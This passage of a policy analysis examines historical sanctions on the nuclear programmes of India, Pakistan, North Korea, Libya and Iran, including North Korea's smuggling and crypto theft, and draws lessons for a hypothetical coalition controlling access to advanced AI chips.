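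Washington soon began to ease the penalties. American farmers stood to lose wheat sales to Pakistan because the sanctions covered the credit that paid for them. In July, two months after the first test, Congress exempted farm exports to both countries. In October it let the president waive many of the other penalties for a year, and Clinton did so in November. Meanwhile, American and Indian negotiators held long talks about limits on India's arsenal. India refused to sign the nuclear test ban treaty or to stop making material for bombs, but it kept to its voluntary halt in testing. In September 2001 President George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining penalties.

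By 2005 the United States wanted India as a partner and a counterweight to China. President Bush offered to reopen civilian nuclear trade, which American law and the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricted because India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Exporting countries had founded the group in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. Its 45 members agreed to exempt India on 6 September 2008, and Congress approved the American agreement a few weeks later. India could now buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. In return it opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to international inspection and kept the other eight for any use it chose.

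### Dependence and competing aims

The table sets what each country could lose beside what else Washington wanted from it at the time.

| Target and period | What it could lose | What else Washington wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Alliance, reactor finance, its largest export market | A stable ally | Cancelled the plant, then suspended the program |
| Taiwan, 1976–78 | Defence treaty, reactor fuel, its largest export market | Better relations with China | Stopped the work, then tried again |
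| Taiwan, 1988 | American weapons, nearly half its export sales | Better relations with China | Closed the reactor |
| Pakistan, 1979 | A small aid program | Little | Carried on |
| Pakistan, 1981–89 | Billions of dollars in aid, and fighter aircraft | Help against the Soviet army | Carried on without testing |
| Pakistan, 1990–98 | Over $500 million a year in aid | Little | Kept the bomb, then tested |
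| India, 1998–2008 | Little aid, some credit and technology | Trade, a partner against China | Kept the bomb and gained nuclear trade |

Dependence on the United States best explains why American pressure worked on South Korea in 1975 but not on Pakistan in 1979. Washington was serious both times, but Pakistan had little to lose. In the 1980s Pakistan had plenty to lose, but the threat failed because Washington needed its help. By 1990 Pakistan still relied on American aid and the United States was willing to act, but Pakistan's nuclear program had already succeeded, so Washington was trying to reverse it rather than stop a purchase.

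The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dependence on the United States, because two other differences made Pakistan harder to stop. Pakistan's main enemy had already tested a nuclear device by 1979, while North Korea had none when Park gave up his plans, so the bomb probably mattered more to Pakistan. Park also needed to buy a complete plant from a government that was willing to lose the sale, whereas Pakistan assembled its own from smuggled parts.

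A sender's other aims can strengthen or weaken its threats. Washington wanted better relations with China in the 1970s, and a Taiwanese bomb would have endangered them, so it pressed Taiwan harder. It pressed Pakistan less because it needed Pakistani territory. Other aims weaken a threat when the target itself can supply what the sender wants. Any state with a large market, a useful location or an important army can do this to some degree.

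The same problem can make inducements fail. Miller thinks they work less well than sanctions and cites Pakistan as an example. Andrew Coe, in the debate that Saunders and colleagues published, replies that Pakistan expected American benefits whether or not it stopped its program. If so, a larger offer would not have produced any more restraint.

The prospect of a waiver also weakens a threat. In the earlier example, the government with a modest prize held back because its expected loss of 75 exceeded its expected gain of 50. If it thinks it can get a waiver after suffering a third of the planned penalty, its expected loss falls to 25, and it goes ahead.

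Congress tried to prevent this by making penalties automatic, with limited success. The Pressler Amendment let the president judge the evidence, and presidents who were supporting a war judged it leniently. The 1994 version of the Glenn Amendment removed that discretion, but Congress changed the law when American wheat sales were at risk. A treaty could make waivers rarer by requiring every member to agree before a penalty ends, but a single member could then block relief for a state that had complied.

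## North Korea: sanctions that did not stop the bomb

The United States never needed North Korea's help the way it needed Pakistan's, and North Korea's economy is less than 2% the size of South Korea's. In 2016 and 2017 the UN Security Council imposed some of the harshest sanctions any country has faced. China and Russia voted for all of them, but North Korea kept its nuclear weapons and built more.

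### From a freeze to six tests

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea froze plutonium production at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, in return for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Washington and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which no other state has done.

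North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council adopted the first of ten sanctions resolutions five days later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea Sanctions Fact Sheet* (2022) pairs the main resolutions with the tests that prompted them.

| Resolution | Date | Prompted by | What the Council cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | First nuclear test | Heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, luxury goods |
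| 1874 | June 2009 | Second nuclear test | All arms exports |
| 2087 | January 2013 | Satellite launch | Assets of more people and companies |
| 2094 | March 2013 | Third nuclear test | Bulk cash and banking services for the weapons programs |
| 2270 | March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test | Aviation fuel, small arms, ties with foreign banks |
| 2321 | November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Copper, nickel, silver and zinc exports, and coal above a cap |
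| 2356 | June 2017 | Missile tests | Assets of more people and companies |
| 2371 | August 2017 | Two long-range missile tests | All coal, iron, lead and seafood exports |
| 2375 | September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Textile exports, natural gas, new work permits abroad |
| 2397 | December 2017 | Long-range missile test | Most refined oil, industrial machinery, all remaining workers abroad |

For ten years the Council mainly targeted weapons, the people who made them and the luxuries of the elite. It began restricting the ordinary economy only after the fourth nuclear test. The last resolution capped North Korea's refined oil imports at 500,000 barrels a year, compared with about 4.5 million imported in 2016, according to Musgrave (2017), *UN Sanctions Against North Korea, 2017*.

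### Income fell and the arsenal grew

North Korea publishes no regular national accounts, so most figures come from South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, which estimates the North's output from production data and South Korean prices. Its *Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2018* (2019) shows that exports fell sharply under the sanctions, from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $1.77 billion in 2017 and $240 million in 2018. South Korea had also closed a joint industrial park in 2016, which ended almost all trade between the two Koreas.

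The economy as a whole was hurt much less. Output fell by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018, partly because of drought. Iraq had held out against far larger losses.

North Korea's exports have never recovered. Officially, they totaled about $2 billion from 2018 to 2025, less than in 2016 alone. Over the same years its arsenal at least tripled. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated it at 10 to 20 warheads at the start of 2018. By January 2026 SIPRI's estimate was 60, twice the figure for 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). North Korea also has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 30 more.

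### China's half-hearted enforcement

China accounted for 98.2% of North Korea's trade in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026). It also supplies most of North Korea's fuel. The effect of sanctions therefore depends largely on whether China is willing to enforce them. For a while it was, since North Korea's exports could not have fallen by 86% in 2018 if Chinese customs officers had kept letting the goods in.

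But China has never pressed hard enough to endanger Kim Jong Un's government. It dislikes the bomb but fears a collapse more, because that could send refugees into China and put a unified Korea, allied to the United States, on its border. This limits the harm sanctions can do, since only China could make them threaten the government's survival. As China's rivalry with the United States deepened, it also had less reason to help Washington. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea for the first time.

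China still enforces some of the rules. Its trade with North Korea is only about half its 2014 peak, according to Jones in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China*, and wigs, which the Council never banned, are among North Korea's main exports. But trade is rising, and in April 2026 it reached $325.8 million, the highest since the Council's sweeping sanctions, Ji reported in the South China Morning Post. In June, President Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang for the first time in seven years.

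### Smuggling at sea

North Korea gets around the limits on oil and coal mostly by ship. A tanker loads fuel legally in another country, meets a North Korean vessel at sea and pumps the cargo across, often with both ships' tracking signals switched off. Coal leaves on ships that fly false flags or none, sometimes with papers that describe it as Russian.

North Korea has been very successful at smuggling in oil. South Korea's intelligence service thinks the North imported more than seven times the permitted amount of refined oil in 2025, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). That would be over 3.5 million barrels. The Council had meant to cut supplies by almost 90% from their 2016 level, but on this estimate the real cut was less than a quarter.

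Coal has been harder to smuggle. The same agency estimates exports of 1.5 million tons in 2025, while China alone bought more than 22 million tons in 2016. According to Reuters' *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026), a Seoul human rights group calls the estimate a "bare minimum" because it amounts to fewer than 40 shiploads. Using satellite images, the group counted 3,756 large ships at five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019, though many of them may have carried other goods. Even so, matching the 2016 sales to China would take more than 560 shiploads a year, and nobody could hide that many without the buyer's help.

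### Stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea has replaced much of its lost export income through theft. Its hackers turned to cryptocurrency around 2017, when the industry was growing fast and had weak security. The fullest account is *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that includes the United States, South Korea and Japan.

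A typical theft begins when a hacker poses as a recruiter or investor and befriends someone at a cryptocurrency company. The hacker then sends a document or coding test containing malicious software, steals the victim's login details and moves the company's coins to North Korean accounts. Since 2024 the most skilled unit has also attacked the outside firms that exchanges pay to guard their coins. It took almost $1.5 billion this way from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, in February 2025, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

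Private traders in China do much of the work of turning the coins into money that North Korea can spend. The monitoring team found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from thefts and remote computer work. By September 2025, it had cashed out everything it took from Bybit.

North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion in 2024. In 2025 it stole more than $2 billion, according to an American government statement in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). That is nearly as much as its official trade deficit that year, which was $2.19 billion. North Koreans who work remotely for foreign companies under false identities bring in another $350 million to $800 million a year, according to CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*.

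The monitoring team estimates that theft supplied about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024, which would put the total at around $3.6 billion, more than the value of all its exports in 2016. That total overstates what North Korea could spend, because the team valued the stolen cryptocurrency on the day of the theft and ignored laundering losses. The team still thinks North Korea probably earned more in 2024 than before the sanctions of 2016 and 2017.

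### Little to lose and a weapon worth keeping

North Korea had little trade for anyone to cut off. Its exports were worth roughly 9% of national income in 2016, compared with about 35% for South Korea in 2017, though the Bank of Korea warns that such comparisons are rough. The United States had the least to withhold, since it had banned almost all trade with North Korea in 1950 and had only partly relaxed the ban since. North Korea is a clear example of the insulated states in Miller's study.

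North Korea's leaders are also hard to deter with an embargo because they can make the population bear the hardship and are willing to cut their own trade. They continued the nuclear program through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. During the pandemic they closed the borders themselves, and exports fell from $278 million in 2019 to $82 million in 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Exports Hit Five-Year High Last Year at $360 Million* (2025).

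Hardship continued even when the economy improved. Jones notes that rice cost more than five times as much in May 2026 as two years earlier. The government had raised state wages and tightened its control of markets and foreign currency, which did more than sanctions to push up the price. But North Koreans cannot vote the government out over the price of rice, and the military runs the coal trade partly with forced labour.

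Above all, Kim seems to think the bomb keeps him in power and alive. North Korean officials often cite the fate of Libya's leader, who had given up his nuclear program. North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution in 2023. In September 2026 its foreign minister said the country was "unchanged in its will to keep nuclear weapons forever", according to *North Korea slams ‘unrealistic’ calls for denuclearization by US, ROK, Japan* (Hou, 2026). Governments say such things partly to bargain, but North Korea has acted consistently with this statement for two decades. In the earlier formula, V is the survival of the government, and sanctions that cost less than a tenth of national income fall far short of outweighing it.

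### Russia changes sides

Russia voted for all ten resolutions, but in September 2023 it began buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine. A UN panel of experts, which had monitored the sanctions since 2009, was investigating the shipments when Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024. The panel closed the next month. The eleven governments in the monitoring team took over its work, but China and Russia do not take part.

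Estimates of the trade vary. One member government told the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that Russian ships carried up to 9 million shells and rockets in 2024, according to the team's report *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). The Open Source Centre, a research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million over a longer period, from August 2023 to March 2025. North Korea also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024 and more than 11,000 soldiers.

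In return, Russia supplied oil, air defence equipment and electronic jammers. It also passed on data about how the missiles performed in Ukraine, which helped North Korea improve their guidance. Sanctions had made such help hard to buy, but North Korea now got it from a permanent member of the Security Council.

The weapons trade also revived the economy. Heavy industry grew by 10.7% in 2024, the fastest rate since the South Korean estimates began, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. The whole economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, its third straight year of growth above 3%, and Jones finds that output now exceeds its 2017 level.

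All ten resolutions are still legally binding, because the Western members can veto any attempt to repeal them. In October 2026 the monitoring governments and the European Union called for full enforcement and welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Reuters' *North Korea says sanctions don’t work to deny its status* (2026) quotes North Korea's reply that sanctions "may work on the weak but never on us".

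The United States spared Pakistan from sanctions in the 1980s because it needed help in a war, and Russia stopped enforcing sanctions against North Korea for the same reason. Any member of an AI coalition might also stop enforcing sanctions if it had something to gain from the outside state, such as access to its models. The risk would be greatest with a member that could block action by the others.

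### The case for sanctions

North Korea is a poor test of whether sanctions deter. The UN Security Council imposed nothing comparable to its 2017 sanctions before the first nuclear test, and by the time it banned coal exports outright that year, North Korea had tested five devices. From then on the aim was compellence, and a very demanding kind, because North Korea would have had to give up finished weapons. A coalition that included a committed China and threatened the 2017 measures before a program began might do better, but nobody has tried this on North Korea.

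The sanctions of 2016 and 2017 did give the countries that imposed them something to bargain with. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift most of them. President Trump wanted more, partly because North Korea had enrichment sites elsewhere, and the talks failed. Kim would hardly have asked for this if the sanctions had not hurt, but he still offered only to limit the program. He had also stopped testing long-range missiles in 2018 and did not resume until 2022. Sanctions may have contributed to that pause, though Kim had already declared his nuclear force complete.

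Whether sanctions slowed the weapons program is harder to establish. Investigators found recently made foreign electronics in North Korean missiles fired at Ukraine, so some parts still get past the embargo. But North Korea also steals designs from foreign defence companies and has accepted military technology from Russia in exchange for weapons, which suggests that it could not easily get such designs and technology before. The long delay that Hufbauer and colleagues saw is plausible, but nobody knows how many warheads North Korea would have today if it had been able to import freely.

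The sanctions may also have discouraged other countries from following North Korea's example. No other country has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 2003. South Korea, where polls regularly find majorities in favour of the country having its own nuclear weapons, would lose far more from a trade embargo than North Korea did. But it also has an American alliance to protect, so its restraint is only weak evidence that the sanctions on North Korea deterred it.

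### What an outside AI project could copy

An outside state could copy much of this. It could find a protector, make its population bear the hardship, value AI as highly as Kim values the bomb, and steal money. If anyone would sell them, $2 billion would buy about 64,000 H100-equivalents at 2025 prices, or 4,000 times what the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites. But while North Korea mines its own uranium and makes its own plutonium, no state that poor can make advanced AI chips, so such a state would have to smuggle them in or get them from its protector. Most states with a serious AI industry also have a lot of trade to lose, unlike North Korea.

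## Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2015: sanctions paired with offers

Libya gave up its nuclear program in December 2003, and Iran accepted strict limits on its program in July 2015. Both governments had defied sanctions for years, and both conceded after the countries imposing the sanctions specified what they would gain by complying. Neither deal lasted, and the way they ended has made similar promises harder to believe. North Korean officials cite Libya's fate when they refuse to disarm.

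### Libya after Lockerbie

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 and began seeking a nuclear bomb the next year. His representatives tried to buy one from China, Pakistan and India, and all three refused. In January 1986 the United States banned most trade with Libya and froze its assets, mainly because Gaddafi supported terrorist groups. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Investigators blamed two Libyan agents.

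When Libya would not hand them over, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions of its own. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*, the Council banned arms sales to Libya and restricted air travel in March 1992. In November 1993 it froze some Libyan assets and banned sales of oil equipment to the country, but it never barred Libya from selling oil.

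The sanctions did slow but lasting damage. In *Who “Won” Libya?*, Jentleson and Whytock put Libya's growth at under 1% a year from 1992 to 1998, though they also blame low oil prices and Gaddafi's mismanagement. American companies had built much of the oil industry, so it needed American parts. The head of Libya's national oil company said in 1999 that its engineers were reconditioning parts from junkyards. By 2003 Libya was producing half as much oil as at its 1970s peak.

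Libya nonetheless decided to revive its nuclear program in 1995, and two years later it ordered centrifuges from Pakistan's A. Q. Khan to enrich uranium. *They Will Laugh at Us* (Pauly 2025), a chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, argues that Gaddafi had no reason to give way because he believed, correctly, that Washington wanted to remove him. American aircraft had bombed one of his homes in 1986. When Libya hinted in 1992 that its weapons programs might be negotiable, the United States showed little interest.

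### The secret talks

By 1998 the coalition behind the UN sanctions was weakening. African and Arab governments wanted to lift them, and Russia and China favoured a compromise. The United States and Britain responded by separating the Lockerbie case from Libya's weapons programs. The Security Council would suspend its sanctions once Libya surrendered the two Lockerbie suspects for trial, while American sanctions would stay until Libya gave up the weapons programs. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions immediately.

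Secret talks with the United States and Britain began the next month. Libya offered to give up its chemical weapons, but the Americans wanted compensation for the Lockerbie families first. Meanwhile, Libya kept buying nuclear equipment. In late 2001 or early 2002 it paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete plant with 10,000 advanced centrifuges.

In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Libya approached British intelligence about a deal on its weapons. British and American officers met the Libyans several times over the next six months but made little progress. Then the CIA learned from informants in Khan's network that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In October officials diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers of parts, which its papers described as "used machine parts".

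The negotiators kept the seizure secret, although some members of the Bush administration wanted to publicise it, and flew to Libya to show the evidence to Gaddafi's intelligence chief. Gaddafi's son later said that this discretion had convinced his father that the two governments were not looking for a pretext for war. Libya let inspectors in within two weeks. In November the CIA gave the Libyans a recording of their program's chief discussing the centrifuge plant with Khan. Pauly notes that Libya admitted more each time, but usually only what the Americans already knew.

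On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would dismantle its nuclear and chemical weapons programs, give up its longer-range missiles and admit international inspectors. It handed over a warhead design it had obtained from Khan, and in January an American airlift removed about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment. A ship left in March with 500 tons more, including the equipment from a uranium conversion plant and five Scud missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Libya Sends Its Nuclear Arms Tools to U.S* (2004). The United States allowed most trade to resume in April 2004 and lifted most of its remaining sanctions in September.

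### Why Gaddafi agreed

President Bush and Vice President Cheney credited the Iraq war for Libya's decision. Cheney often pointed out that Libya made its announcement five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. But Libya had offered a deal on chemical weapons in 1999, and it had shown inspectors the most secret parts of its nuclear program before the capture. Pauly finds that Saddam's capture nearly wrecked the agreement, because Gaddafi feared that a confession would give the United States a reason to attack him next. British Prime Minister Tony Blair had to telephone Gaddafi to reassure him.

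Jentleson and Whytock think that fear of force played a part, though probably not the largest. They give more weight to sanctions and to repeated American assurances that Libya had to change its policies but not its government. Libya's rising oil revenue counts against sanctions as the explanation. It grew from under $6 billion in 1998 to almost $12 billion a year between 2000 and 2003, so Gaddafi had more money when he gave in than when he was holding out. Jentleson and Whytock reply that by then he had sided with officials who wanted foreign investment, and that Libya needed American technology to revive its ageing oilfields.

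Gaddafi had faced American sanctions and the threat of American bombing since 1986. But after 1998 he could settle one dispute at a time and had some reason to believe he would stay in power. Sanctions mattered because the United States could offer to lift them.

Libya also had little to give up. It had received only two complete centrifuges of the advanced type it had ordered, and its only finished set of older centrifuges had nine machines. UN inspectors found no evidence that anyone had started to build a weapon. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the program, calls Libya's effort more a plan than a program. Pauly objects that Libya's leaders thought they were a few years from a bomb, and the earlier formula uses the target's own estimate of success.

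Either way, denying Libya nuclear technology had helped. In the 1980s American pressure stopped Argentina from selling Libya a plutonium facility and a Belgian company from helping with uranium conversion. Refusals like these left Libya reliant on a smuggling network that the CIA could infiltrate.

### The air campaign of 2011

In June 2006 Britain and Libya signed a letter in which each promised not to use force against the other. In 2011 Libyans rose up against Gaddafi. Britain, the United States and other NATO members bombed his forces under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October.

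Pauly compared the memoirs of people who took part in the American decision. Most worried about an imminent massacre, and hardly anyone raised the 2003 bargain. President Obama recalls that "a few younger staffers" warned that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons.

Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time, drew that lesson within days of the first bombs and mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. Iran still made a deal four years later, but unlike Libya, it kept thousands of centrifuges, so it could resume enrichment if the other side broke its word.

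### Oil and banking sanctions on Iran

In 2002 Iranian exiles revealed that their government had secret nuclear sites. Iran said it wanted nuclear power, not weapons. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006 and demanded that Iran stop all enrichment. The United States had been sanctioning Iran since 1979 with little effect, because Iran could trade with Europe and Asia instead.

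The measures of 2010 to 2012 closed off much of that trade. In July 2010 Congress threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks. In December 2011 it extended the threat to banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. It exempted countries that kept reducing their purchases, so China and India could continue to buy some Iranian oil. The European Union, which had been buying about a fifth of Iran's oil exports, stopped in July 2012.

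Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2013. The economy shrank by about 7% in 2012, and the currency lost more than half its value. Other countries were able to join the sanctions because Saudi Arabia and American shale producers were pumping more oil, but few sanctioned states have a main export that is so easy to replace.

Iran's nuclear program grew anyway. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges when the Council first acted and about 19,000 by late 2013, roughly half of them running. The embargo on nuclear goods didn't stop the program because Iran could make the centrifuges itself.

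Sanctions helped bring Iran to an agreement. *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) credits the combination of pressure and incentives, and the election in June 2013 of President Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to end Iran's isolation. But the United States had also changed its position. In secret talks in Oman before the election, American officials had indicated that Iran might keep some enrichment. *Assessing the Net Effects of Sanctions on the Proliferation of Weapons* (Alexander, 2012) had predicted that sanctions on Iran would probably fail unless American policy changed.

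The two sides reached an interim deal in November 2013, sixteen months after the European oil embargo began. The sanctions led only to a compromise, since Iran never accepted the Council's original demand to stop all enrichment.

### The 2015 agreement

Iran reached the final agreement in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It had to shut down two-thirds of its centrifuges and cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98%. The table compares the program before the agreement, under the agreement's limits and just before the strikes of June 2025. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, typically 3% to 5% of the uranium used in power stations and about 90% of the uranium used in bombs.

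| | Peak before the deal | Under the deal | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | About 6,100 | About 20,000, mostly faster models |
| Enriched uranium | More than 10,000 kg | 300 kg | About 9,900 kg |
| Highest enrichment | 20% | 3.67% | 60% |
| Time to enrich enough for one bomb | 2 to 3 months | A year | Under a week |

The last row shows the deal's main purpose. If Iran broke the limits, other governments would have about a year to notice and respond before Iran had enough material for one bomb. Building the weapon itself would take longer. Most of the limits on enrichment would expire after ten to fifteen years, but Iran also accepted unusually intrusive inspections.

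The sanctions were lifted in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the steps it had agreed to. Its oil exports roughly doubled within a year. Many large Western banks still stayed away, because other American sanctions remained and a mistake could cost them billions in fines.

The agreement also included a procedure, called snapback, for restoring UN sanctions. Any party could complain to the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because any permanent member could veto that vote, Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. If the United States abandoned the agreement, Iran had no similar remedy except to restart its centrifuges.

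### The American withdrawal

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and began restoring American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for militias abroad. His demands now went far beyond the nuclear program.

European governments opposed the decision, but their companies left Iran anyway to protect their business in the United States. The United States alone could therefore take away most of the sanctions relief that six governments had promised. Iran's oil exports fell below 500,000 barrels a day by the end of 2019, and Millar and colleagues report that the currency lost more than 60% of its value in a year.

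This time the pressure brought no concession. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits in steps, and in April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%. Reaching that level takes most of the work needed to make bomb-grade uranium.

Comparing the two rounds of sanctions suggests that economic damage alone did not produce the 2015 deal, because Iran's loss of oil exports was at least as severe after 2018 as in 2012. The comparison is imperfect because other conditions had changed. In the second round, the United States demanded more, had little support from other governments and had just broken its own promise. Iran had also become better at hiding its oil sales, most of which went to China.

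President Biden tried to revive the agreement. Iran asked for an assurance that the next president would not abandon it again, but Biden could not give one. The European Leadership Network (2021) considered the demand legitimate and proposed technical steps to make the promise of relief more believable. The talks broke down in 2022.

### When sanctions gave way to force

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. The United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June, including an enrichment plant inside a mountain. The attacks badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. But Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further, and inspectors could no longer check where it was.

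Britain, France and Germany then used the snapback procedure, and UN sanctions returned at the end of September. Russia and China, which had voted for the sanctions in 2010, called the move invalid and refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. Although sanctions had badly weakened Iran, it was still able to hurt almost every other country by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. In June the two sides agreed on a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive its sanctions without ending them permanently. Plans also included a $300 billion reconstruction fund, according to AFP's *US says Iran agrees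 to dilute uranium under peace deal*.

The memorandum left the nuclear dispute unresolved. In November Qatar and Pakistan proposed limiting Iran's enrichment to 3.67%, according to Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), citing the broadcaster Al Arabiya. That was also the 2015 limit. But Iran's security chief repeated that its enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. By 21 November the talks had stalled over the stockpile and mediators were warning of renewed conflict, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

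Military force put thousands of Iranian centrifuges out of action in days, which the sanctions restored in 2018 had failed to do in seven years. But it left the fate of the uranium unresolved and ended the inspectors' access. Force can also make a program harder to find. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Libya tried to keep its own enrichment sites secret and mobile.

The draft by Scher and colleagues also allows for force as a fallback. Bombing a data centre destroys the chips, but a trained model's weights are harder to eliminate. Like Iran's uranium stockpile, they could survive a strike, because the state can copy them onto a few drives and hide them. It would still need chips to use the model, though far fewer than it needed for training.

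### What the two deals had in common

The governments of Libya and Iran could each meet the demands made of them and survive. Gaddafi had to give up weapons but could stay in power, and Iran had to limit enrichment but could continue it. Neither country had reached a deal while the United States wanted more.

Both countries also wanted the particular relief on offer. Libya needed American oil technology, and Iran needed to sell oil and use foreign banks. Inspections let each country prove that it had complied, so the states imposing sanctions did not have to rely on trust when deciding whether to lift them.

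Jentleson and Whytock consider broad international support essential as well. It clearly was for Iran, which could otherwise have sold its oil elsewhere. A broad coalition got Libya to surrender the Lockerbie suspects, but the UN Security Council had already lifted its sanctions when Gaddafi gave up his weapons. By then the pressure came mainly from the United States, whose companies had technology that Libya could not easily get elsewhere. A coalition can therefore be small if its members control something the target needs, as the makers of advanced AI chips do.

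### Why relief is hard to believe

The target usually has to give up something lasting in return for something the sender can take back. A state that has shipped out its uranium needs years to replace it, even though a president can restore sanctions with a signature. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) agrees with Miller that threats fail if the target expects to suffer whatever it does. A stronger threat can make this problem worse, because a sender able to destroy the target's economy or government may not stop after the first concession.

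Elections add to the problem because one president's promise does not bind the next. A crisis unrelated to the original bargain may also arise later, as in Libya. Manara Magazine (2026) argues that the American withdrawal of 2018 destroyed the value of any later assurance to Iran. That seems too strong, since Iran kept negotiating, but Iran did have good reason to ask for more in advance.

The earlier formula can include an offer. The state now goes ahead with its project when

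p × V > q × C + r × B

B is the value of the benefit that the state would receive only if it complied, and r is the state's estimate of the chance that it would get and keep that benefit. The government with a modest prize and doubtful senders expected to gain $50 billion from building and lose $30 billion to sanctions, so it went ahead. Suppose the coalition also offers chips that the government values at $40 billion. If the government sees an 80% chance that the coalition will keep its word, the offer is worth $32 billion, the right-hand side rises to $62 billion, and the government holds back. At 25%, the offer is worth $10 billion, the right-hand side is only $40 billion, and the government builds.

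For a government that sees a decisive prize of $10 trillion, the expected gain is $5 trillion, far more than any offer of chips would be worth.

### Supervised chips as an offer

The chips that Scher and colleagues would offer to members keep working for years after delivery, whereas a sanctions waiver is valuable only while it lasts. A coalition could therefore hand over much of the benefit at the start, so the state would not have to rely on the next American president to honor the deal.

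Supervision takes away part of this advantage, because a coalition that can disable the chips or close the site can withdraw the benefit whenever it likes. The offer to use the coalition's own clusters is weaker still, because the state would never possess the hardware. Arrangements that are safer for the coalition therefore give the state less reassurance.

Iran's agreement suggests a compromise. Iran stored its surplus centrifuges at home under inspectors' seals, so it could bring them back into use if the deal collapsed, but other governments would notice. An AI coalition could likewise let a state keep its surplus chips under seal. The coalition would then also have something to lose by breaking its promises, because the state could restart the chips. But the coalition would have less time to respond if the state cheated, since a sealed data centre might take only days to restart.

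Supervised chips would also appeal to some states more than others. A government that wants AI for its hospitals and companies and cannot get the hardware elsewhere would find them useful, much as Libya found American technology useful. But they would offer little to a government that wants to lead the world in AI, because supervision is meant to prevent that.

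## Computer embargoes on France, India, the Soviet Union and Russia

Governments refused to sell each other large computers long before anyone trained AI models on them, and for a similar reason: the same fast computer can forecast the weather or help design a warhead. France, India, the Soviet Union and Russia all responded by trying to build their own. They succeeded, but mostly failed to catch up with the countries that had refused to sell to them.

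### France and the hydrogen bomb

France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960 and planned to build a hydrogen bomb next, which uses nuclear fusion and can be far more powerful. Weapon designers simulate explosions on computers, and the fastest computers were American. The United States did not want France to have nuclear forces outside NATO's control. In April 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* directed officials to withhold help that would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of the French effort.

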